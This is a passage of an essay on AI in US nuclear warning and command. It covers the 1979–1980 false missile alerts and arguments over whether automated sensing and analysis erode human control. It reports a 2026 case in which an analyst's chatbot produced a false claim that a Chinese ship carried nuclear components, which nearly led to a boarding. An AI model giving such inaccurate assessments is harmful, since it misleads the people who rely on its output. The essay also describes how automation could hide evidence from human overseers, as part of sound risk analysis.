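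"Confidence" also had more than one meaning. It could mean trust in the data, as in NORAD's "system confidence", which Budura's paper mentions, and NORAD's announcement on 6 June that it had no confidence in the displays. In Blair's timeline, the crews instead report their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. An officer could be sure that a satellite was working properly and still be unsure whether it had detected an attack or a test.

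In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that adding launch under attack to US war plans weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. The decision to launch therefore depends more on the crews' first report, for which Blair allows three minutes.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all showed a mass missile attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive headline. GAO attributed this to test data entering the live warning computers. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing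 its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved onto the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

The conference had to establish whether the attack was real. The picture was little help because its designers had meant it to look like an attack. The useful evidence came from outside the faulty computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the warning center contacted radar sites, which detected no missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that satellite data had still not confirmed an attack after six minutes.

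By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president or the defense secretary on board. A few days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the beginning they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Their doubt seems not to have reached the White House. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff, retells Brzezinski's account of the night in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. In this account, Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom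 called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The Archive and Gates connect this call with the November alarm, but the time of night and the jump in numbers fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. The first false display that night appeared at 2:26 a.m., and the counts included 200, 220 and 2,020. Gates, who wrote years later and at second hand, may have merged the two events. If the story is even roughly right, the adviser who would have woken the president heard the computer's count before he heard that the sensors did not support it.

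### 3 and 6 June 1980

A failed 46-cent chip caused the June alarms. To check that its lines to the other posts worked, NORAD continuously sent them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the device that prepared these messages, and when it failed, 2s randomly replaced some of the zeros. The computer that analysed the sensor data was not at fault. NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual because they received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

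On 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine missiles on their way to the United States and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The Department of Defense memo that Secretary Harold Brown sent to Carter gives the most detailed timeline. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. At six minutes its screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and the senior duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the screen showed 220 ICBMs, all apparently already landed.

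Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. He also asked NORAD for its assessment, and NORAD replied that the country was not under attack.

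Under its standing procedures, Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for takeoff as soon as the threat assessment conference convened. The aircraft took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed there was no threat, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a Soviet ICBM would have taken to arrive.

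NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault returned on 6 June. Engineers had installed a software check after 3 June to catch exactly this error, but the check did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup center's showed 2,020. SAC crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers convened a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

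Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step, but GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater are more convincing about a US launch, since no conference reached the president and starting engines falls far short of an attack. But they also described "an air of confusion" after officers had recognized the error, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

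### Precautions before the answer

SAC acted on data it doubted because a missile could destroy its bombers on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 the bombers waited on the ground. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter that SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' alert status on any warning indication, even if an attack later proved unlikely. Brown was confident that people would prevent anything irreversible.

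In the March 1980 incident, precautions began before the conference did. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC's readiness changed at 9:30 p.m. The conference began at 9:32, and the president's command aircraft started to roll in the same minute. Officers ended the call five minutes later because the missiles had come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

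After June 1980, officials gave NORAD's confidence report more influence over these precautions. According to Budura's paper, SAC would move its forces only after NORAD stated a certain level of confidence, apparently medium or high, or after SAC received data directly from the sensors. A display alone would no longer be enough. This made another needless engine start less likely, but it also meant that NORAD's stated confidence could lead SAC to move bombers.

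Engineers also changed the messages so that line checks no longer looked like attack warnings, and NORAD got a display of everything it sent out. NORAD also built a separate $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks away from the live system. But GAO testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped, and that computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically.

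### Where software would set the terms of the call

Members of a threat assessment conference answer the question they are given, using the evidence they are shown. In 1980, duty officers and fairly simple displays determined both the question and the evidence. A more capable automated system could determine much of both before anyone spoke, even if it had no authority to give an order.

Automated attack assessment could affect whether a threat assessment conference takes place at all. The March 1980 conference began because of a "threat fan", the area in which a missile might land given what the computer knew of its flight. For one missile, the fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to convene it. Software that predicted the missile's path more precisely could have made the conference unnecessary.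 If software also convened the conference automatically, its designers would set the threshold in advance, and the duty officer would lose some discretion. If they set the threshold too low, aircraft would be moved needlessly, as on 3 June, and if they set it too high, the conference would start minutes late in a real attack.

The label given to an event may also affect what officers discuss. On 3 June they spent the early part of the incident asking where the data came from. Officers are more likely to ask that if a call opens with "unexplained launch data" than if it opens with "attack", when they are more likely to simply agree or object. This is an inference, since no published account describes two calls that differed only in their label. But the Pacific Command takeoff does show that a label can have an effect of its own, because the command reacted to the conference's name even though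 the conference was held to report that nothing was wrong.

Designers would have to map a numerical confidence onto the existing levels of no, medium and high. If, for example, they set the threshold for medium at 60 percent, a reading of 62 would start the presidential notification and a reading of 58 would not. The crews could overrule the number, but they would have three minutes to find a reason, and experiments on machine advice give mixed evidence on whether they would do so. The confidence level's effect on bombers and presidential notification is documented, but the effect of a machine-generated percentage on the crew's choice of level is not.

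Predicted targets can change what people on the call think about. On 3 October 1979, Odom received a call at four in the morning about a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This is only one man's reaction, but others could react the same way. A map that marked Washington as a target would give everyone in the city an urgent reason to discuss evacuation, leaving less time to discuss whether the missile existed.

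None of the 1979 and 1980 conferences got as far as response options, so these cases provide no evidence of how the order of a list would affect the choice. The option listed first might look like the recommended one. The timing of the list could also matter, because a list of responses presupposes an attack, and in Blair's timeline the options come before the radar check.

Senators Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command decide whether the country was under attack and another manage the response, because both jobs would be done under extreme pressure and call for different considerations. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, though nobody they interviewed disagreed. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner describe warning, decision support and targeting as one continuous cycle, in which a newly detected launch can quickly lead to new target priorities. Software built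 that way would combine the two judgments the senators wanted to separate, even if each command kept its own commander.

A conference has the most trouble noticing what the display leaves out. In June 1980, the mismatch between screens was one of the three signs of an error. Part of the immediate repair was to switch NORAD to a backup computer that gave every command center the same information. This removed a source of confusion, but it also meant that a future error could look the same everywhere. AI that fuses many sensors into a single picture would remove even more of the discrepancies that can reveal an error. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that poorly applied automation could make early warning more opaque to its users, who might then surrender their judgment to it in a crisis. The 1980 alarms support the concern about opacity better than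 the concern about surrendered judgment, because officers who could see the sensor data continued to rely on their own judgment.

### Raw tracks and "attack, 94 percent"

A hypothetical duty officer has two displays. One lists the tracks, with the time and sensor for each detection and the predicted landing area. The other shows "attack, 94 percent", an invented figure.

With the first display, the officer can ask why the satellites detected 200 launches and the coastal radars detected none, or why the count jumped from 2 to 200 in seconds. Questions like these exposed the June error. With the second display, the officer has to decide whether to trust the system. The officer would need to know how often it had been right in similar cases, but there has never been a real missile attack on the United States to test it against.

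A single figure can also hide a fault that a list would expose. The chip that failed in June turned zeros into 2s and produced a report that 220 missiles had already landed, which was clearly false because no one had noticed an explosion. If the same fault had struck a message reading "attack, 000 percent", it could have produced 022 percent, which looks like an ordinary reading. Better analysis would not have helped, because the error occurred after the analysis was finished.

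The simulated data in the November alarm were designed to look like an attack, so a program that judged only those data would probably have given a high figure. A program that also checked the live satellites and radars might have given a low one, and faster than the officers could phone the sites. The reliability of a fused figure therefore depends on whether the sensors behind it are independent, and the officer cannot tell that from the figure alone.

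Even raw tracks have already been filtered by software that identifies which heat sources resemble missiles. In a large attack there would be far too many tracks for anyone to read in three minutes, so some kind of summary is unavoidable. Hart and Goldwater accepted that nobody could do the job without computers, and Brown told Carter that short flight times made a "semi-automated" system necessary.

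A display could show the summary and the evidence together, such as "attack, 94 percent; satellites: 200 launches; radars: none", so that the officer sees both the machine's conclusion and the best reason to doubt it. The displays of 1980 came close to this. According to the Department of Defense memo, the same boards displayed missile counts and sensor indications, and the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the false counts appeared without any sensor indications.

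## The case that humans keep control if they choose and execute

Officials who want AI in nuclear command respond to worries about misleading displays by saying that a person will still make the decision. At a symposium panel in 2025, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, told anyone concerned about this not to worry. "There will always be that human in the loop," he said, naming the president as that human. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reported the panel and collected earlier statements by General Cotton. In October 2024, as head of STRATCOM, Cotton said that AI would inform leaders faster but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". A month later he said that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear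 war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Admiral Correll, who took over from Cotton in December 2025, told a House subcommittee that AI, autonomous weapons and sensors are changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Gebara's assurance is about who gives the order. To show that people would also keep control of the outcome, its defenders need several more claims, which officers and analysts have made in different places. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

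1. Machines have done much of the work of missile warning for decades, and none has gained the authority to launch.
2. People working without machines also make mistakes, especially under pressure.
3. Faster analysis leaves the president more minutes to deliberate.
4. The president can decline to launch, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate later.
5. A wrong assessment therefore has to get past the warning crews, the commanders on the conference call and the president before it causes a launch.

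The argument makes two claims about formal authority, that no machine may order a launch and that the president may refuse to order one. Critics largely agree with both. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that launch decisions should remain "the sole domain of human leaders". The rest of the argument concerns effective control, which depends on whether the president would have good information and enough time, and on whether the people in the chain would catch an error.

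### Decades of automated warning

In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) responded to a proposal for an automated American retaliation system. They argued that the United States could not keep AI out of NC3 because some was already there, and that the useful questions were where to add more, how much, and at what risk. They wrote that both superpowers built the most advanced AI of the day into early warning during the Cold War, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system left a person in charge.

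They also tried to estimate how much of NC3 could use deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. From public sources they identified 99 of the 200 or more systems in NC3, and after interviewing experts they judged about 39 percent of the 99 to be plausible candidates. They applied that share to the highest published count of 240 systems and got more than 93 candidates. None of the designers they spoke to said they planned to use deep learning in these systems.

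Reiner and Wehsener's examples are mostly communications equipment, such as a radio receiver and parts of a submarine's radio room. This supports the case that humans keep control, because a program that cleans up a radio signal does not affect anyone's judgment about an attack. But the estimate excludes space systems, including the satellites that detect missile launches, and Reiner and Wehsener considered many space systems prime candidates too.

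The main objection is that the older systems followed written rules, and neural networks do not. Paul Scharre made this point in a debate held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and published as CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). He said that when conventional software contributes to an air crash, investigators can read the code and work out what went wrong, but they cannot do this with a neural network because its answer depends on an enormous number of connections. Decades of experience with rule-based systems therefore tell us little about how well officers could supervise a neural network.

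Reiner and Wehsener themselves raised the related problem that errors could accumulate as one program passes its output to another. For example, if ten programs in a row are each right 99 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain is right only about 90 percent of the time. They also asked how deep learning would affect dual phenomenology. If similar networks interpreted the satellite and radar data, the two checks might share a weakness even though the sensors did not.

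Defenders reply that engineers can test for such problems. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who was on Gebara's panel, said that robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) recommended learning from less dangerous military uses first, but wrote that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. Four years later, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) that the 30 participants in a workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put AI into NC3.

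### What people get wrong without machines

In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unattended for 36 hours without anyone noticing they were missing. At the debate, Scharre cited this as a reason to doubt that the military could add AI safely. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University countered that an automated reminder to check where the weapons were might have helped. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful, but objected to systems too complex for their operators to understand.

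Rautenbach (2022) argues more broadly in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when the risk of nuclear use is greatest, but that machine learning's own flaws could raise the risk "subtly and without warning". Hruby and Miller mention software that could distinguish a nuclear missile from a conventional one, or detect that no massive attack was under way while panic spread on social media. If such software worked, a government that refused to use it would be accepting avoidable false alarms.

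Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy at the State Department and the White House, takes this view. In his interview with ChinaTalk, he called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI would benefit early warning so much. He thought only the decision to use nuclear weapons had to stay with the president. Scharre had accepted part of this a year before the debate, when he and Michael Depp wrote in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning if properly implemented. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the military could implement AI properly.

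Scharre doubts this because nobody can measure the machine's error rate in a real nuclear crisis. Developers can test self-driving cars on the roads where people will use them and compare their accidents with those of human drivers, but they can't test nuclear warning programs under equivalent conditions. A program could outperform the crews at assessing thousands of ordinary launches and still fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

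The human record in missile warning is also better than the 2007 incident suggests. In the worst false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people corrected the computers. Defenders can answer that a handful of alarms is a small sample, and that crews now have far more data to deal with. Cotton spoke of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor". There is therefore a strong case for some software, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether an attack is under way, since people have been fairly good at making that judgment.

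### Who gets the saved minutes

Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the debate, would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, but not to release weapons without human supervision, though she admitted to exaggerating a little. She argued that an ICBM's flight time is more or less fixed, so processing data faster gives the person who has to respond more "decision space." Hruby and Miller put the current decision time at about 15 minutes and note that strategists have long thought more time would make a crisis more stable. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi suggested that a president with more time might make a more prudent choice, including riding out the attack.

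Blair's timeline gives a rough idea of how much time faster analysis could save. If software did the crews' three-minute assessment instantly and nothing else changed, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. That would be a large improvement, but it is the most that faster analysis could achieve at this step.

The three extra minutes would also come before radar could confirm an attack. Ground radars cannot detect the missiles until minute ten at the earliest, whatever software is used. If the briefing ended at minute seven instead of minute ten, as it does now, the president would have only satellite evidence during those three minutes. Hruby and Miller also suggest that if a satellite detected a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, the system could warn leaders before a second sensor confirmed it. Leaders could adjust their options if the confirmation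 never came. This would give them the most time possible, but the warning would rest on weaker evidence.

The president might not receive the time that automation saves. Warning crews might use it to check their work, which would probably be a good use. The STRATCOM commander might use it to give a longer briefing, or planners might treat it as a safety margin for launching the ICBMs. Such choices would probably go into procedures and exercises years before a crisis, and the public statements by Cotton and Mineiro do not make clear who would make them.

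Cotton gave a different example of saving time. If a president asked for a particular plan, Cotton would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". The time saved would matter most in a slower crisis, or to a president who disliked the preplanned options. But during those two hours the president could also think, call an ally or learn that an early report was wrong. Faster staff work would let the president weigh better options, or order a strike two hours sooner.

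Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI analysis could encourage leaders to decide more quickly and so speed up the whole conflict. They offered no measurements to support this, but those who argue that humans would keep control have none showing that leaders would use the time saved to deliberate. According to the workshop report, the expected gain in decision time has not been tested against other ways of achieving it.

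Faster attacks make the minutes saved by automation more valuable but harder to keep. Even three extra minutes would transform the decision about how to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine. Hypersonic missiles fly low enough that ground radars detect them late, and they can manoeuvre, which makes their targets hard to predict. Software predicts a manoeuvring missile's target more accurately the longer it tracks the missile, but Hruby and Miller point out that waiting for a better prediction leaves the decision-maker less time.

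The adversary can also respond. Hruby and Miller describe how Russia might think a new US tracking network would help shoot down its missiles, and look for other ways to get through. Suppose software gave the president ten minutes to decide instead of seven, and a new Russian weapon then cut the time back to seven. The crews would now depend on the software for those seven minutes. Defenders would reply that without the software the president would have only four. That is a good reason to adopt it, but it would only offset the Russian weapon, and the president would have no more control than today.

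Leaders can gain much more time without AI. Hruby and Miller, who support AI in early warning under careful conditions, say that faster warning is not "the only or necessarily the best" method. They describe a proposal by retired Admiral James Winnefeld called "decide under attack". While missiles seemed to be in flight, the president would decide what the forces should do if nuclear explosions followed and killed him. The forces would act only after confirming several explosions and waiting a number of hours, so a false warning would not lead to a launch.

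### A president who can wait

Submarines make it practical for the president to exercise the right to refuse. A president who doubts a warning can wait for the first explosions, knowing the United States could still retaliate. NC3 also includes what Mineiro called the "thin line", the part that must keep working through the first strike and the response to it. If the submarines and the thin line both survive, the president does not have to launch on a warning, however certain it seems.

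One objection is that waiting is risky even if the submarines survive. The ICBMs could be destroyed in their silos, and advisers would have only minutes to explain this risk to the president. The president or the communication links might not survive either, and submarines that receive no order might not fire. Winnefeld's proposal accounts for the president's death by settling the order beforehand, but it still relies on communications that work hours after an attack. Defenders would say that the United States has strong reasons to strengthen those links, and that AI could help by finding a working route for the order. Hruby and Miller think this use of AI would probably be stabilizing.

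Better sensing could also weaken the submarines' protection. Hruby and Miller say advanced sea-based sensors might one day find submarines, though many technical obstacles remain. They are more worried about mobile missiles on land, which satellites and AI may already be making easier to find. China and North Korea rely on such missiles, and might adopt a policy of launching on warning if they expected to lose them in a first strike. Their leaders could then have less time to decide, even if AI gave an American president more.

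The submarine argument is also in tension with the argument about saved minutes. If the president can safely wait, the few minutes saved by faster analysis matter much less. If the president cannot wait, those minutes matter a great deal, but so does a wrong assessment, because the president has little chance to recover from it. Defenders can partly reconcile the two arguments by saying that a president who could safely wait might still feel pressed to act. Better analysis might then give the president the confidence to hold back, though its accuracy would matter more than its speed.

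### How many people have to be wrong

The argument that an error must get past several people is persuasive only if they can judge independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew, the commander and the president would each catch nine out of ten false assessments. If their judgments were independent, only one false assessment in a thousand would get past all three. If they all relied on the same output and had no other evidence, the second and third person would add little, and close to one in ten could get through. Adding people therefore helps much less than adding sources of evidence. Scharre's example was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while human operators were nominally in control.

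AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that elected leaders have too much confidence in their own judgment to defer to an AI about nuclear war. This is plausible if an AI recommends a launch. It is less convincing if AI is used for warning, because the president would hear from a four-star officer that an attack was under way, and might not know how much of that assessment came from software or have an independent opinion about the infrared satellite data.

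A better reply is that presidents have always relied on other people's analysis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* compares teams of AI models to an amplified version of the staffs that already combine different kinds of expertise for leaders. No president has personally checked the radar tracks, so effective control cannot require it. But a president can ask a commander what the evidence is and why it is convincing. If the commander can only repeat the software's conclusion, the president loses the explanation a human staff could have given. Hruby and Miller accept that a person in the loop may struggle to notice an AI error or produce an independent result in time. They therefore want transparent systems, but wrote in 2021 that such systems did not yet exist.

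Officers' descriptions of the human role show the same difficulty. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said at the 2025 panel that a person had to stay in the loop to make sure the data was "exactly right", because AI is only as good as its data and the data might be corrupt. He also said that AI would have to work out the safest route for a message because a human operator could not do so among so many signals. If the volume and speed of the data are the reasons for using AI, they also make the data harder for a person to check.

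At the debate, the moderator asked Mineiro who would be responsible if AI contributed to a bad decision. She answered that responsibility always returned to the person with the authority to decide. When asked, she also said that investigators could not always trace who was responsible for the information behind that decision. Her first answer was about formal authority and her second about effective control, and both seem right.

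Human checks also take time, so some of the minutes saved may come from removing them. According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that he favoured a human on the loop for missile detection. He wanted to take advantage of the machine's speed. With a human on the loop, the crew would supervise the system but would no longer have to approve each warning before it went further. The president would still choose, and might have more time to do so, but a false warning could more easily bypass one of the people who could have stopped it.

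## The case that automating sensing and analysis shifts control

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five US missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at the console, according to NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*, and had to work out what the alert meant. He decided it was a false alarm because, by the usual account, he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

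Petrov had no authority to launch. A machine had done the sensing and a first round of inference, and he worked entirely at the analysis stage, judging the result. Yet the outcome may have depended on him more than on the people who could give the order. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale* argues that Soviet leaders might have ordered a nuclear strike if he had reported an attack. They might also have doubted the report.

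If software had done Petrov's job and passed the alert on with high confidence, the Soviet leader would have had the same formal authority but one fewer person to catch the mistake. The loss of that human check is the core of the case that automating sensing and analysis shifts control. The example doesn't show how often this would happen, since a different officer might have believed the alert and better software might have recognized that sunlight had caused it.

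### Shanahan's argument

John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Kimball's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Shanahan thinks launch decisions should stay with human leaders. In his September 2025 article, he wrote that the danger of automating launch authority is well understood and that governments could prohibit it fairly easily. He was more worried that AI would give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make nuclear decisions. An error in one program could spread to others, and officers under stress might trust the result too much to stop the error.

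He distinguished nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which provides the means of exercising it. AI could change the information that reaches the person who holds that authority without changing the authority itself.

Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. This is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's March 2025 testimony, which Shanahan quotes. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he expects much of the influence to come from AI in neighbouring systems.

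A year later, Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, said that the most consequential risks might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, rather than from direct authority over weapons. He added that the most advanced models increase automation bias but also bring something "more insidious", which he called "epistemic capture". One reading that fits the rest of his argument is that epistemic capture may keep officers from ever seeing the contrary evidence that automation bias would lead them to ignore.

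Alice Saltini's work with Mishra and Reiner supports part of this argument. They describe warning, decision support and targeting as one continuous cycle. If they are right, a mistaken assessment can affect the choice of response even when no software has authority over that choice. Shanahan cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) among existing studies of AI in nuclear operations, but thinks few studies cover all the systems that influence a nuclear decision.

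### Five ways control could move

The general worry covers at least five mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

One way automated analysis can shift control is by filtering evidence, because people can't weigh what they never see. Suppose a program ranks intelligence reports for a warning centre during a crisis with Russia. It puts images of missile launchers leaving their base at the top and leaves out a routine notice that the same unit holds an exercise every October. Everything the officers see is true, but they get the wrong impression. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss a habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People make the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist.

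Filtering can also hide a real attack. If software dismisses a faint heat source as a forest fire, the crew has no alert to question. But removing the filters isn't a solution, because AI could also overwhelm decision-makers with information, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Catching a wrongly dismissed signal depends on someone having both the access and the time to check the discarded data.

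Even if all the evidence is on the screen, the first label can affect how people interpret it. A country may move its mobile missiles out of their bases to prepare an attack, or because it fears that an enemy is about to destroy them. Software could label such a movement in China "preparing to launch" or "dispersing". Amoroso and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a starting point. If a satellite then detected a hot object near the missiles, a crew that had read "preparing to launch" would already be inclined to interpret it as a launch. The "left of launch" systems that The New Republic describes are meant to predict launches, so they could supply such labels before any missile flew.

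AI could also leave people with less time to check, although supporters expect it to save time. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone has to verify the machine's result even if it has a good test record. High average accuracy doesn't show whether the program is right about a particular warning. Machine-learning programs also make mistakes that a person with the same data would easily avoid, and they are opaque, which slows checking. If software did the crews' first assessment instantly, saving the three minutes in Blair's timeline, but officers then needed four minutes to check the result, the president would have a minute less than now. The four minutes are invented, and a well-designed display might make checking much quicker.

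People might also skip the check. Amoroso and colleagues cite press investigations in which anonymous sources described the Israeli military's use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, and another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The time pressure in those conventional strikes came from management, whereas in nuclear warning it would come from the missile's flight time. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state to adopt launch on warning, which would put its leaders under the same time pressure.

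Over time, officers could lose the skill to judge a warning unaided. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that AI gradually erodes it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues similarly that tools that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgment. According to Blair, US warning crews must assess an event every day, often an ordinary missile launch. If software cleared the ordinary launches, the crews would see only the ambiguous ones and have less experience to compare them with.

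Exercises could replace some of this practice. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* also suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. That experience could teach officers when to distrust a program, but it wouldn't necessarily teach them to do the program's job. Testing crews regularly with the software switched off would show whether their skills were declining.

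The last mechanism is influence from AI outside NC3. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story came from four anonymous sources. As The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells it, an intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard report, and commanders treated it like any other. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

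One of CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* presents it as somewhat reassuring that the human in the loop worked, but also identifies a serious vulnerability. Both conclusions seem fair. Officials caught the error, but they had far more time to deal with a cargo ship than they would with a missile. A similar false report that Chinese crews were loading warheads at a port might go unquestioned until a satellite alert arrived, when nobody would have time to trace the report's source.

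Shanahan had described this route a year earlier, when he warned that nuclear decision-makers might not know that AI was shaping their understanding of events. It may also be the route most likely to be operating already, because Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI in areas including intelligence analysis and planning. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. But the report on the Chinese ship looked like any other, so a disclosure rule would have worked only if the analyst had followed it.

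### Measuring a person's share

To show that control has shifted, critics need a way to measure how much of an outcome still depends on a person. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a measure from the four-stage model. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, assign variables to what the machine and the person each do at the stages of acquisition, analysis and selection, and another to the action that results. They then calculate how much of the variation in the action the machine's variables leave unexplained:

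Person's share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action carried out, and Y is everything the machine has sensed, inferred and selected. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has none. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action, and the numerator is the uncertainty left once the machine's output is known. The person's share is 0 if the output always determines the action and 1 if the output has no bearing on it.

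Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon that identifies targets while a person makes the final decision to fire. They assumed that the person behaves rationally, knows how good the machine is and has some independent information about the target. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20 percent. If it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the person had to approve each shot or could only stop it, because the model ignored time pressure.

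The person's share rose again if the person and the designers disagreed strongly about which errors were worse. It could reach 40 to 50 percent even with a machine three times as good. This gives some support to those who expect people to keep control, since a president who feared a mistaken launch much more than the software's designers did would rely less on the software. But the weapon's operator had independent information, which a president who heard only the software's conclusion would lack.

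*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with how people used a decision aid.

In a hypothetical case, a machine displays "attack" half the time and "no attack" otherwise. A person passes the result on but randomly reverses it in a fraction r of cases. The final result is still equally likely to be either one, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The formula gives the person's share as the uncertainty about whether the person reversed the result: −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

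| Results reversed at random | Calculation | Person's share |
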